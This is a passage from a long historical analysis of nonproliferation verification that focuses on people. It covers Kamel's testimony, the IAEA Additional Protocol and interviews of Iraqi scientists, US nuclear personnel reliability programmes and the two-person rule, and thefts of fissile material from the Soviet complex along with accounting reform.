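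UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records what Kamel told inspectors when they met. He confirmed that Rashdiyah had been the main centrifuge site and said that Iraq had pointed inspectors to Tuwaitha to divert their attention. He said that nuclear work had stopped, but that the blueprints survived on microfiche and that officials had asked staff to take documents home. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. His former colleagues said he had started a crash programme in 1990. He denied that there had been one, but he had an obvious motive to do so, as they had to blame a man who had left. Kamel was a valuable source, but inspectors could not simply take his word, and the documents gave them a way to check it.

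In early 1996 Hussein Kamel and his brother accepted assurances from Baghdad and went home, where Saddam's secret services killed them, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003). FAIR's *Star witness on Iraq said weapons were destroyed* reports that UNSCOM later told the Security Council its eight years of work fell into two parts, before and after Kamel's departure from Iraq.

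### The Additional Protocol and the state-level approach

Iraq showed the IAEA that a declaration could be correct but badly incomplete. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's Board of Governors decided that inspectors had the right and the duty to check for undeclared as well as declared material. Governments then had to agree on what inspectors could do to carry out those checks.

Some of the new measures were arguably legal already. But member states preferred explicit new authority, to avoid a long and possibly inconclusive argument about which measures needed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014). The officials who drafted the text in 1995 and 1996 considered amending INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement. They wrote an addition instead because reopening the agreement might have weakened it, one of them told PNNL.

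The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA about its nuclear fuel-cycle research, everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take environmental samples, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. Most of this would have made it harder for Iraq to hide its work in the 1980s, since a government can leave uranium out of its records more easily than it can hide a research programme, the factories that supply it and the dust from its machines. But a government willing to lie about uranium may also lie about research, so inspectors need other information to compare with the declaration.

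That comparison is the purpose of the state-level approach, which the IAEA has used under that name since 2004. Analysts look at a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole instead of checking each plant separately against a standard list. They ask whether the country has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant, or hidden material or activities elsewhere. They use inspection results, open sources and satellite images. Governments can also contribute intelligence, since the IAEA's statute says members should share information they think would help the agency.

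By 2014 the IAEA had written tailored plans for 53 states. Other members had questions about how the approach worked. In response, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) stated that the approach created no new rights or obligations and that accountancy would remain central.

These reforms extended the IAEA's monitoring from material to activities, but hardly to people. Pierre Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, had to propose an amendment to let inspectors learn who had carried out nuclear research in a state that had broken its agreement. Intelligence is a partial exception, because a government may pass on a tip from an informant whom the IAEA will never meet. The agency doesn't recruit spies, but it may still benefit from their information or be misled by their mistakes.

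### Whether the IAEA may question people

The IAEA's statute gives inspectors a right of access "to any person", but the Additional Protocol does not repeat it. Goldschmidt, who had headed the agency's safeguards department, argued that inspectors should still be able to rely on this right for interviews, because the NPT requires safeguards agreements to be in accordance with the statute. He wrote that in practice the IAEA's staff had not felt able to use it.

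François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, agreed that the Additional Protocol does not provide for interviews with scientists but thought the information-gathering provisions of the basic safeguards agreement could cover them. The IAEA was more cautious when investigating Iran's past concealment. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* listed access to more individuals among the steps he wanted from Iran, and said the investigation had to go beyond both agreements.

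The Board of Governors can ask for such access, as it did with Iran in February 2006, but Goldschmidt points out that its request is not binding unless the Security Council backs it. The Council backed the Board's request to Iran but did not define what Iran had to allow. Goldschmidt proposed a standing arrangement under which the Council would automatically grant the IAEA temporary rights, including access to individuals, in any state that had broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA can currently request an interview almost anywhere, but it needs the Council's authority to require one.

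### Resolution 1441 and the private interviews

The Council gave that authority for Iraq on 8 November 2002. Inspectors had been out of the country since December 1998, when the IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues but still had questions about the past programme. Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), ordered Iraq to allow private interviews with anyone the inspectors chose. The inspectors could hold these interviews without Iraqi observers, inside or outside the country, and could help interviewees and their families to travel. They could also demand the names of everyone who had ever worked on Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological or ballistic missile programmes.

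Iraq eventually gave the IAEA a list of 430 key technical staff from its old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces. People were listed because of their past jobs, whether or not they were individually under suspicion. The list came very close to the tracking of scientists that the 1946 board had considered so obnoxious, though it covered one country that had already hidden a weapons programme.

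Getting these people to talk alone was much harder. The IAEA worked alongside UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, which Hans Blix led. The IAEA (2003) reported that on 25 January 2003 one of its teams flew by helicopter to interview someone in private, but he declined, so an Iraqi official sat in. By 28 January, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to another IAEA statement (2003). Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* quoted one scientist, Abdel Nour, who told reporters that he had asked for an official to attend and added, "We have nothing to hide in Iraq."

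The first breakthrough came on 7 February 2003, when UNMOVIC interviewed a senior scientist and a missile expert without an Iraqi witness and the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer, as the IAEA (2003) announced that night. But a week later ElBaradei told the Security Council that the people his inspectors had interviewed in private had tape-recorded the conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From the U.N. Reports* (2003). A scientist could presumably have used a recording to prove to his own government that he had said nothing disloyal.

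UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested by the time the inspectors left in March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) reports that the agency interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it chose. Only two agreed to talk both alone and without being taped.

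Nobody was interviewed abroad. In March ElBaradei told the Security Council, in a speech that the IAEA published, that interviewing people abroad "may be the best way to ensure that interviews are free", and Blix also intended to request such interviews. The IAEA had settled the practical arrangements, including guarantees of asylum, before it had to withdraw. One of the inspectors in the PNNL conversation had always doubted the idea. Despite the resolution's promises about families, he expected that an interviewee would leave his behind and so still not be free to talk, a concern that Kamel's death can't have eased.

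In Baghdad interviews, the same inspector made it a rule never to tell an Iraqi that he was lying, because he thought that a person repeating the official line was doing a job under pressure. The technique makes sense, but interviewing scientists in private could change little, because the Iraqi government, unlike the inspectors, had the power to punish them. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that Iraq's regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all the interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

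Still, the IAEA found that most of its 17 interviews had significantly improved its understanding of what Iraq could now do. From the staff list and interviews with centrifuge experts, it worked out that less than a third of the old centrifuge group remained at the successor company. The core of expertise that existed in 1990 had largely broken up. This was evidence against a revived programme, and measuring uranium could not have supplied it.

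UNMOVIC needed witnesses even more, because Iraq said it had destroyed biological and chemical weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Iraq named people who had taken part in destroying its anthrax, but the inspectors had to leave before interviewing them.

### Evidence for a programme that did not exist

The American and British case for invading Iraq included the claim that Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb again. Part of the evidence was that it had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which some people thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the IAEA investigated the attempted purchases and found nothing to contradict that explanation. The IAEA also checked the magnets that Iraq had declared and found that none could be used directly in a centrifuge.

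Several governments gave the IAEA documents describing an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The agency concluded that the documents were forged, and outside experts agreed. It had repeatedly asked governments for information its inspectors could act on, and it received more towards the end, but the amount remained limited.

Defectors such as Khidhir Hamza added to the alarm. Hamza had worked in the nuclear programme before leaving Iraq, and he later warned American audiences that Saddam was rebuilding it. In the 1995 interview, the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero had shown Kamel a document connected with Hamza, and both men judged it a fake. Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar". Kamel was not a neutral judge of other defectors, but his remark was a reason to check Hamza's claims carefully.

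Officials also used Kamel's testimony selectively. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, pointed out that when Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, spoke at the UN in 2003, he cited Kamel's information about Iraq's weapons without mentioning Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed them. Both the information and the statement were seven years old and could not prove what Iraq had done since.

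Meanwhile the inspectors did extensive physical checks. Between November 2002 and March 2003 the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 places, sampled Iraq's rivers and air, and drove a radiation detector about 8,000 km around the country. In December it counted, weighed and tested the uranium still stored at Tuwaitha and found no discrepancies. By 17 March it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. ElBaradei thought that with two or three more months he could have given the Council credible assurance, though not certainty.

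Iraq's earlier deceptions made people reluctant to accept this. In the early 1990s, inspectors who took the government at its word would have missed most of the programme, so by 2003 a lack of evidence could look like good concealment. As at Tokai, a gap in the records was a reason to keep looking. But when Blix discussed the chemical and biological weapons that Iraq had failed to account for, he called it unjustified to assume that a weapon exists merely because it is unaccounted for, according to the United Nations summary of his speech.

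Human sources in Iraq were most reliable when inspectors could check their statements against documents, sites and other sources' accounts. Relying on them was most dangerous when a government wanted to believe them and had no inspectors in Iraq to verify their claims.

The invasion began on 19 March 2003. Coalition forces then detained and questioned many senior Iraqi scientists, whom the old regime could no longer intimidate, but by mid-May nobody had reported an important lead, according to the Acronym Institute. The search continued for more than a year and found no revived nuclear programme.

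## Personnel reliability programmes in the United States and elsewhere

A personnel reliability programme screens the people who work with a government's own nuclear weapons and fissile material, and keeps observing them. The government can read their medical records, test their urine and question their colleagues, and it can make consent to all this a condition of the job. The inspectors in Iraq had much less power, because they could only ask scientists to talk, and the scientists had more to fear from their own government.

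The United States has two personnel reliability programmes. The Defense Department set up its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s for people who handle, guard or could launch nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose sites build and dismantle the weapons, runs the Human Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the two as closely related, but they assess people differently and have different appeal processes.

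### An employee in the Defense programme

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) classifies jobs by access to weapons and knowledge of them. An Air Force technician who works on warheads has a "critical" job because she can reach a weapon and knows enough to tamper with it unnoticed. A crane operator who moves weapons has access without that knowledge, so the job is "controlled", as are most guards' jobs. Clerks and cooks without access are outside the programme. Commanders must keep the number of designated jobs as low as the work allows.

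A candidate for a critical job normally needs a favourable background investigation, completed within the past five years, for a Top Secret clearance. Investigators repeat it every five years. Medical staff review her health records and refer anything doubtful to a designated clinician, who can bring in a mental health specialist. She also takes drug tests. Her certifying official, an officer or civilian manager who works with her closely enough to judge her, reads her personnel file and interviews her in person. Among other things, the official looks for "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

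Staff remain under observation after they are certified, including when they are off duty. They must agree to let officials see their police, credit and mental health records. Debt counts against them because they might break the law to pay it off, and unexplained wealth counts against them because it may come from crime. They must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability.

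If the police then stop her for drunk driving, the certifying official must at least suspend her from nuclear duties. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. If the official decides she no longer meets the standard, she gets the reasons in writing within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then checks the decision and may ask for her explanation. If this official agrees, the removal goes on her permanent record, and she can return only with approval from the head of her service or agency. If she has an alcohol use disorder, she first needs treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

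The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), an earlier directive, stated that removal was neither a punishment nor grounds for one, and that someone unfit for nuclear work might be suitable for other duties. Removal is mild compared with what an Iraqi scientist risked, but the technician has limited protection against a mistaken judgment, because under the current manual a certifying official can remove her simply for having lost confidence in her.

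### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department created its current programme in 2004 by merging two older ones, one for people with access to nuclear material and one for people who worked directly on nuclear explosives. Supervisors, medical staff, managers and security officials review each participant every year.

The Department of Energy's psychological assessment is more systematic than the Defense programme's. According to the department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), everyone in the programme has an interview with a psychologist every year and takes a written psychological test every third year. The Defense programme involves a mental health specialist only if the records or the person's behaviour suggest a need.

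The 2004 rule also introduced random alcohol tests. People who work on nuclear explosives, and others whom managers designate, may not drink in the eight hours before work. The department argued that someone impaired by alcohol could accidentally detonate a nuclear explosive or shoot somebody while guarding one, and that this risk outweighed the intrusion on privacy.

A Department of Energy employee has stronger rights of appeal. A supervisor can remove her from sensitive work immediately as a precaution. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), which amended the rule, requires written notice within five business days of a temporary removal. If a manager then revokes her certification, she can ask the manager to reconsider or request a hearing before an administrative judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to an Under Secretary. Applicants who have never held certification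 don't have these rights.

During consultation on the 2018 changes, a contractor at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina complained that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective. In response, the department tied each removal to a list of behaviours and conditions. It also lowered the threshold for a safety concern from a "substantial" probability of harm to a "reasonable" one, which gave managers some discretion.

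### The two-person rule

Screening cannot guarantee that everyone who passes is honest and well, so the two-person rule limits what any one person can do. It requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or its controls, and each must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) lists the Air Force launch crews' version of the rule and the two reliability programmes as parts of the same system of safeguards.

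The Defense manual also applies this reasoning to people outside the programme. A visitor doesn't count as having access if a certified person who could detect tampering is watching. Newcomers can sometimes start work before their background investigation is complete, but two people with this interim status may not form a team.

Suppose, for illustration, that one certified person in 1,000 would be willing to steal. Under the two-person rule, if commanders pair people at random and one partner's willingness is unrelated to the other's, both will be willing in about one pair in a million. The real protection is smaller, because a thief can recruit a friend, bribe or threaten a partner, or wait until the partner stops paying attention. Screening reduces the share of people willing to steal, and the two-person rule multiplies that benefit as long as the partners watch each other.

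### How many people, and why they lost certification

Herbert Abrams of Stanford University collected the Defense Department's annual figures for 1975 to 1990 in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). These figures show that the programme covered 119,625 people in 1975, an average of about 99,000 in the 1980s, and 66,510 in 1990. Abrams attributed the decline to fewer weapons and storage sites, and to automated security that needed fewer guards. In 1992, congressional auditors expected further cuts in the nuclear forces to reduce the number significantly again.

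The Energy programme is much smaller. Paperwork estimates in the *Human Reliabilty Program Burden Hours Report* imply that it covered about 10,000 to 11,500 people in the late 2000s.

Between 1975 and 1990 the Defense Department removed about 66,000 people from its programme, for these reasons:

| Reason | People removed |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable | 13,413 |
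| Court martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Few of the people removed can have been would-be thieves or saboteurs. The programme screened for anyone whose judgment might fail near a nuclear weapon, and drugs alone accounted for 30% of removals. Removals ran at 4 to 5% of participants a year until 1983, then fell to about 3%. Abrams thought the fall was mainly due to the military's drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy, which began in 1981 and was followed by a sharp drop in drug use throughout the forces. He found no evidence that commanders had become more lenient.

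He was less convincing when he inferred from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Commanders had found and removed those people over a year, and not all of them for instability. The number who remained unnoticed could have been larger or smaller than 1,900.

*Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a profile of removals from one of the Energy Department's older programmes between 1992 and 2000, found that most people were removed because they retired, their paperwork was late or their job changed. Generally less than 5% of removals in a year had to do with loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. This figure isn't comparable with the Defense Department's 3%, which is a share of everyone in that department's programme.

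### What colleagues knew

Between January 1989 and January 1990, four violent incidents involved people connected with the nuclear submarine base at Bangor, Washington, where 1,024 people held certification. In the first, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. In the last, a missile technician killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then himself.

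Their colleagues had seen warning signs in both cases. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) summarises the Navy's investigation, which found that the Marine's comrades had not reported him because he was always "joking around". The technician's peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone, but none of this reached the officials responsible for certifying him.

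A third case at Bangor is harder to blame on a failure to report warning signs. In July 1989 a technician from another submarine murdered an elderly couple in their home. According to Abrams, the Navy reportedly reviewed his records and found nothing wrong with the screening. Better reporting might have stopped the man with the handgun, but reporting depends on someone noticing a problem first.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, visited four military sites between 1990 and 1992. A senior Defense official told the auditors that reports from peers were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors. Melman had hoped that ordinary citizens would inform on their own governments, but by this official's account even the American military's carefully selected staff rarely reported colleagues to their supervisors.

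The auditors found weaknesses in the formal checks as well. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files they examined showed drug use before the person joined the military, with no explanation of why the certifying official had accepted it. The Navy had no rule requiring repeat background investigations. GAO described its review as limited, and the Defense Department was already rewriting the rules. The draft required people to report their colleagues and stated that failing to do so could cast doubt on their own reliability.

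Problems continued under the stricter rules. In 2013 there were several misconduct cases among American nuclear staff, and Chatham House, a British research institute, mentions an officer caught asleep with a door open, in breach of the rules. The Air Force later suspended 34 missile launch officers accused of cheating in proficiency tests (Common Dreams, 2014). Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug use among launch officers. If the accusations were right, many people presumably knew and said nothing.

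Spies are harder to screen out, because they have every reason to look reliable. American courts convicted 80 people of espionage between 1982 and 1999. According to GAO's *Inadequate Personnel Security Investigations Pose National Security Risks* (2000), 68 of them worked for the Defense Department, and all had passed an investigation and held a clearance. These cases show that a clearance proves little about a determined insider, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many would-be spies the investigations turned away or discouraged. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who have studied insider threats in nuclear and other organisations, warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem.

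Closer observation has drawbacks, some of which make the workforce less reliable. By the mid-2010s some Air Force and Navy units were suspending people for a sprained ankle or an eye appointment. The Defense Department's rules didn't require this, and the units did it largely to avoid criticism from inspectors. Some conscientious staff skipped needed medical care to stay on duty, and other staff claimed to be stressed to get out of unpopular shifts.

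### A record without a catastrophe

The main argument for the programmes is that, despite a number of accidents and close calls, no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident and nobody has launched one without authority (Rowan 2015, *A Perfect Record*).

A 60-year record without a disaster caused by an unreliable insider is only weak evidence that the programme works, because such disasters would probably be rare even without screening. Suppose the annual risk without screening were 1%. The chance of getting through 60 years without a disaster would then be about 55% (0.99^60). If the programme cut the annual risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 94%. A clean record is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the programme works very well as if it does nothing.

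The programmes operate alongside guards, locks and the two-person rule, and weapons have built-in features that prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion. Even if someone showed that these measures together had prevented a disaster, it would be hard to tell how much screening had contributed.

Removals also do not settle whether the programmes work. A commander who takes a heavy drinker off nuclear duty has reduced a risk, but nobody can know what that person would otherwise have done. A falling removal rate might mean that staff have become more reliable or that commanders have stopped looking. Better evidence would come from tests with known answers, such as checking how many recorded warning signs reach a supervisor. The Navy's inquiries after Bangor were a crude test of this kind, and the results were poor.

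The programme is also least certain in a major crisis, when the stakes are highest. The 1993 directive accepted that the programme's procedures might be impractical during the transition to war, although commanders were still supposed to choose the most reliable people available. Even a good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence of who would have had charge of the weapons in such a crisis.

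### Screening in other countries

According to the Department of Defense, NATO countries whose staff have access to American nuclear weapons must run their own equivalent of the American personnel reliability programme.

The Soviet Union selected the people in its nuclear forces, but outsiders knew little about how, and Abrams could find no written description of its guidelines. He reported that recruits for the air force and the strategic rocket forces needed a "sound" political background, and that Russians held most of the sensitive nuclear posts although they made up barely half the population. He thought the Soviet Union probably had screening and monitoring similar to the American kind. Selecting people by ethnicity and politics is also a way of watching them, but it tests whether they belong to a trusted group and may miss the drinking, debt or illness that the American programme looks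 for.

No international body inspects personnel reliability programmes. The IAEA's nuclear security guidance recommends that governments check the trustworthiness of people with access to nuclear material, but it is not binding, unlike a safeguards agreement. Pakistan introduced its own screening of nuclear staff after 2001. It already had nuclear weapons by then, so the screening could only affect whether weapons, material or knowledge reached others.

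### Whether this counts as nonproliferation

A defender of the chokepoint claim could object that the American programmes protect the country's own arsenal against accidents, sabotage and unauthorised launches, and that keeping launch crews sober does nothing to stop another country from building a bomb. That objection is fair for much of the Defense programme. The suicide at Bangor was a failure to look after a young Marine and a risk to the base, but it was not a proliferation problem.

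The objection does not apply to people who handle fissile material. The Energy Department's older programme covered staff who transported the most heavily protected quantities of special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium, or had direct access to them. The current Defense manual includes anyone who could divert specified quantities while "acting alone". An employee who stole such material could supply a group unable to produce its own, and Soviet and Russian employees did steal fissile material.

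These employees matter more because material accountancy has limits. Honest workers, and partners who watch each other, can protect against a theft that would probably not show up in a large plant's records.

Screening people cannot stop a government from building its own bomb. To protect against theft, however, the United States guarded the scarce fissile material and also monitored people in designated jobs. Even in the 1980s, the Defense Department's personnel reliability programme covered fewer than one American in 2,000.

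## The Soviet nuclear complex: closed cities, thefts and accounting reform

The Soviet Union watched far more people than the United States did to protect its nuclear material, but kept much worse accounts of the material itself. At the end of the 1990s about 750,000 people, roughly one Russian in 200, still lived in ten closed cities that existed for nuclear weapons work. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the government lost some of its control over nuclear workers, while the plutonium and HEU stayed where they were. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether guarding fissile material also requires watching people, but wages, borders and policing changed in the same few years, which makes the effect of weaker control over workers hard to isolate.

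### Ten cities behind double fences

Secret police officers helped run the Soviet bomb programme from the start of its rapid expansion. Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership set up a committee to build a bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, in charge. The CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* attributes the security services' large role partly to the need for absolute secrecy and partly to their resources, which included labourers from the Gulag. Purges after Beria's execution in 1953 reduced the number of secret police officers in the programme, but the restrictions on everyone else remained.

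Bukharin, Cochran and Norris (1999) describe the ten closed nuclear cities in *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities*. Five made fissile material, and the other five designed or assembled warheads. Soviet maps omitted the cities, and officials gave them code names such as Arzamas-16, which combined the name of a town some distance away with a postal number. Interior Ministry troops guarded a double fence around each city. The nuclear plants inside had their own fences and patrols, and the security service decided who could enter the city.

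Only about 130,000 of the 750,000 residents of the closed nuclear cities worked at nuclear facilities, half of them in defence programmes. (The population figure is uncertain, and NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives 600,000.) The fence around a closed city enclosed children, teachers and shopkeepers as well as nuclear workers, whereas an American technician's family did not have to join the reliability programme that her job required. Nobody could come or go without permission, and many residents never left, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history project. In return they had better housing, food and health care than most Soviet citizens.

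*Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia*, a 1999 study by a committee of the American National Academies, reports that security over almost all the material was very tight in Soviet times. Managers, workers and guards were well paid and respected, and hardly anyone questioned their loyalty. The KGB watched them, as it watched everybody. The Soviet government relied more on large numbers of guards than on alarms and sensors.

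According to Bukharin and colleagues, the Soviet government closed the cities to prevent sabotage and keep the work secret. Theft was probably not the main worry, but the same restrictions made it difficult, since a thief would have had to get the uranium out of the plant and the city, then find a buyer in a country with closed borders.

### Accounts kept for the production plan

Soviet plants kept their records mostly by hand, and the records were often incomplete or hard to retrieve. Some managers reportedly kept a reserve of material off the books in case they fell short of their production quotas. The National Academies heard of serious errors, including one plant that had recorded highly enriched uranium as low-enriched uranium.

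A manager worried about his quota had good reason to keep a secret reserve, but theft from it would not create a shortfall in the accounts. The IAEA did not audit these accounts because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

By the late 1990s the American government estimated that Russia had about 150 tonnes of plutonium and 1,200 tonnes of HEU, with half of this material outside weapons. The 75 tonnes of plutonium outside weapons amount to more than 9,000 significant quantities, each roughly enough for one bomb. A 1% error in that figure would be enough plutonium for more than 90 bombs. In 1997 American intelligence agencies concluded that "the Russians may not know where all their material is located."

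None of this had mattered as much while the KGB and the guards were doing their jobs.

### After the controls weakened

In the early 1990s the Russian atomic energy ministry told its institutes to become less dependent on government money. Their budgets collapsed, and private security firms hired away reliable guards whose pay had become uncertain. Security brought in no income, so managers gave it low priority.

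Scientists at two closed cities, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had gone unpaid for about three months by March 1995, according to an American contact whom Guy Roberts cites in a mid-1990s paper for the US Air Force Academy. Roberts thought the main threat was a corrupt insider who knew the plant. He also describes an American official who noticed new motion detectors while visiting a Russian nuclear facility. When the official later asked about them, the Russians said they had put the detectors up only for his visit, because somebody might otherwise have stolen them.

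Conditions worsened again in the financial crisis of 1998. Some guards had no winter uniforms, many were not being paid, and the National Academies committee heard of guards who had left their posts to look for food. The US Energy Department spent about $600,000 that winter on emergency help.

The Soviet government watched its nuclear workers and looked after them. Surveillance and good pay declined together, so nobody can say how much of the workers' earlier honesty was due to fear and how much to a decent salary and a sense of importance. Locks and ledgers also need money, but the collapse shows that a system that relies on people becomes dangerous when the government can no longer pay or supervise them, because they still have to support themselves.

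### How the thefts came to light

Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, list 18 significant incidents involving plutonium or HEU linked to the former Soviet republics between 1991 and 2001. In most of the early cases, an employee acting alone stole the material because he was desperate for money. The thieves were generally amateurs with no buyer, and most of the people who offered to buy the material were undercover police or intelligence officers.

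The earliest known thief was Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Between May and September 1992 he stole about 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium in small amounts. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and his duties included weighing and accounting for highly enriched uranium, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. PBS reports that he wanted enough money for a new stove and refrigerator. Nobody noticed the thefts because the institute expected to lose some uranium in processing and had no detectors at the doors, according to the American documentary series Frontline.

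Police found Smirnov's uranium by chance. They arrested him in October 1992 on suspicion of stealing equipment from Luch, according to a 2002 GAO review of smuggling cases. Potter and Sokova instead attribute the discovery to an unrelated investigation at the Podolsk railway station. A court gave him three years' probation.

Material control worked better in a naval theft in July 1993. Two sailors, one of them a guard, took two fuel rods containing 1.8 kg of 36% enriched uranium from a store at Andreyeva Guba, near Murmansk. Even a poor accounting system can work when missing items are easy to see, and security officers noticed the loss and caught the men the same day. They received prison sentences of four and five years.

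In November 1993, thieves at the nearby Sevmorput shipyard took fuel containing 4.5 kg of 20% enriched uranium and kept it in a garage for months. The police heard about it only because a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker reported him. Two men went to prison and a court acquitted the third. The co-worker's report was close to what Melman had hoped for in 1958, although the co-worker was reporting thieves to his own government.

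In August 1994, German police posing as buyers seized 363 g of plutonium at Munich airport, in a suitcase that had arrived from Moscow. The plutonium probably came from a research institute at Obninsk, where Russian authorities later arrested several accomplices. The couriers, a Colombian and two Spaniards, were sentenced to between three and almost five years. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, which reprints GAO's notes on the cases, Germany expelled them halfway through their sentences. A sting like this can prove that someone can supply plutonium but not that a real buyer existed, and the police's offer of money may even encourage a theft.

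In Prague that December, an anonymous tip led police to a parked car, where they seized 2.7 kg of 87.7% enriched uranium, probably also from Obninsk. The smugglers, who included a former nuclear institute worker, had brought it into the country by train and spent about six months trying to sell it. A Czech judge sentenced several of them to between 18 months and eight years.

The full list of 18 incidents divides up as follows:

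| How the case came to light | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Police or security officers ran a sting | 3 |
| Someone tipped off the authorities | 2 |
| Police found the material while investigating something else | 3 |
| Guards or inspectors found that stock was missing | 2 |
| Customs officers searched a car | 1 |
| Police or security services made the discovery, but the list does not explain what led them to it | 7 |

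Only two of the 18 cases therefore came to light because stock was missing, and one of those took years to discover. In 1997, a Russian team reached an abandoned institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, and could not find about 2 kg of HEU listed in a 1992 inventory.

According to GAO's list of 20 incidents, which overlaps with this one, police investigations uncovered 17. One of the three exceptions was a seizure at a Bulgarian border post in 1999, and even that began with suspicion of the driver. A customs officer thought he fitted the profile of a smuggler and found a document about uranium among his papers. When the driver then offered a bribe, the officer searched the car thoroughly.

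Potter and Sokova could not confirm the source of the material in 12 of their 18 cases. If Russian accounts had been accurate, material seized in Germany should have matched a recorded loss at some plant. Some governments may have known the source and not disclosed it, but it seems likely that many plants could not tell whether any of their material was missing.

None of the six confirmed sources was in a closed city. They were research institutes, a fuel factory and naval stores, and the civilian ones had less strict security even in Soviet times. This is some evidence that the old controls on people still worked where they survived, although the closed cities also had more guards and fences. It is also possible that thieves in the closed cities were better at avoiding discovery.

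Apart from a disputed plot in 1998, no theft on the list involved more than about 11% of a significant quantity. As the chokepoint claim predicts, scarcity protected the world, since even people who worked with fissile material every day found it difficult to collect enough for a bomb. But a buyer who found enough sellers could have assembled a bomb's worth from several thefts.

### Rebuilding the controls on material

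The main American remedy was the material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) programme. It paid for barriers and alarms, and for seals, bar codes and exit detectors so that nobody could move a container unnoticed. It also gave the plants measuring equipment and inventory systems to replace their handwritten books.

In some places, the only "lock" on a container of fissile material had been a wax seal that a thief could easily have removed and replaced, according to the US-Korea Institute's *Nuclear Security 2012*.

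The two governments began discussing the work in 1992, but slow negotiations delayed joint projects until 1994. The American budget rose from $3 million in 1993 to $132 million in 1998. By then the Energy Department estimated that more than 400 buildings needed better security. It had started work at almost every site, but in only some of the buildings.

The United States wanted to see what it had paid for, but Russia did not want Americans to learn the details of its weapons. At Mayak, where the two countries built a store for 25,000 containers, the Americans asked for proof that the material came from warheads. Russia refused to let them take samples, which could have revealed its warhead designs. The American share of the cost rose from $275 million to about $421 million.

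The upgrades took nearly twice as long as planned, but by October 2009 the programme had completed work at 210 storage sites. American estimates at the time put the number of buildings with fissile material in the former Soviet Union at 215 to 245. Some sites could not afford spare parts or electricity for the alarms, and some guards had not been trained to use the equipment.

Potter and Sokova found no confirmed significant incident between mid-1995 and 1998, apart from the possible loss at Sukhumi. Some analysts credited Western help with stopping the thefts, but the timing makes that doubtful. The programme had spent only about $30 million by the end of the 1995 budget year, and hundreds of buildings still lacked proper protection three years later. Better policing may have discouraged thieves, or they may have become harder to catch.

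Better accounting at least revealed discrepancies to investigate. In October 2001 an official of the Russian nuclear regulator told an IAEA meeting about a "loss of nuclear material" of the highest consequence. The amount a plant received differed from the amount on the sender's shipping document. The cause could have been a theft in transit, a theft and a forged document at the sending plant, or a clerical error. Instruments can detect such a discrepancy, but someone then has to question the people who recorded the figures.

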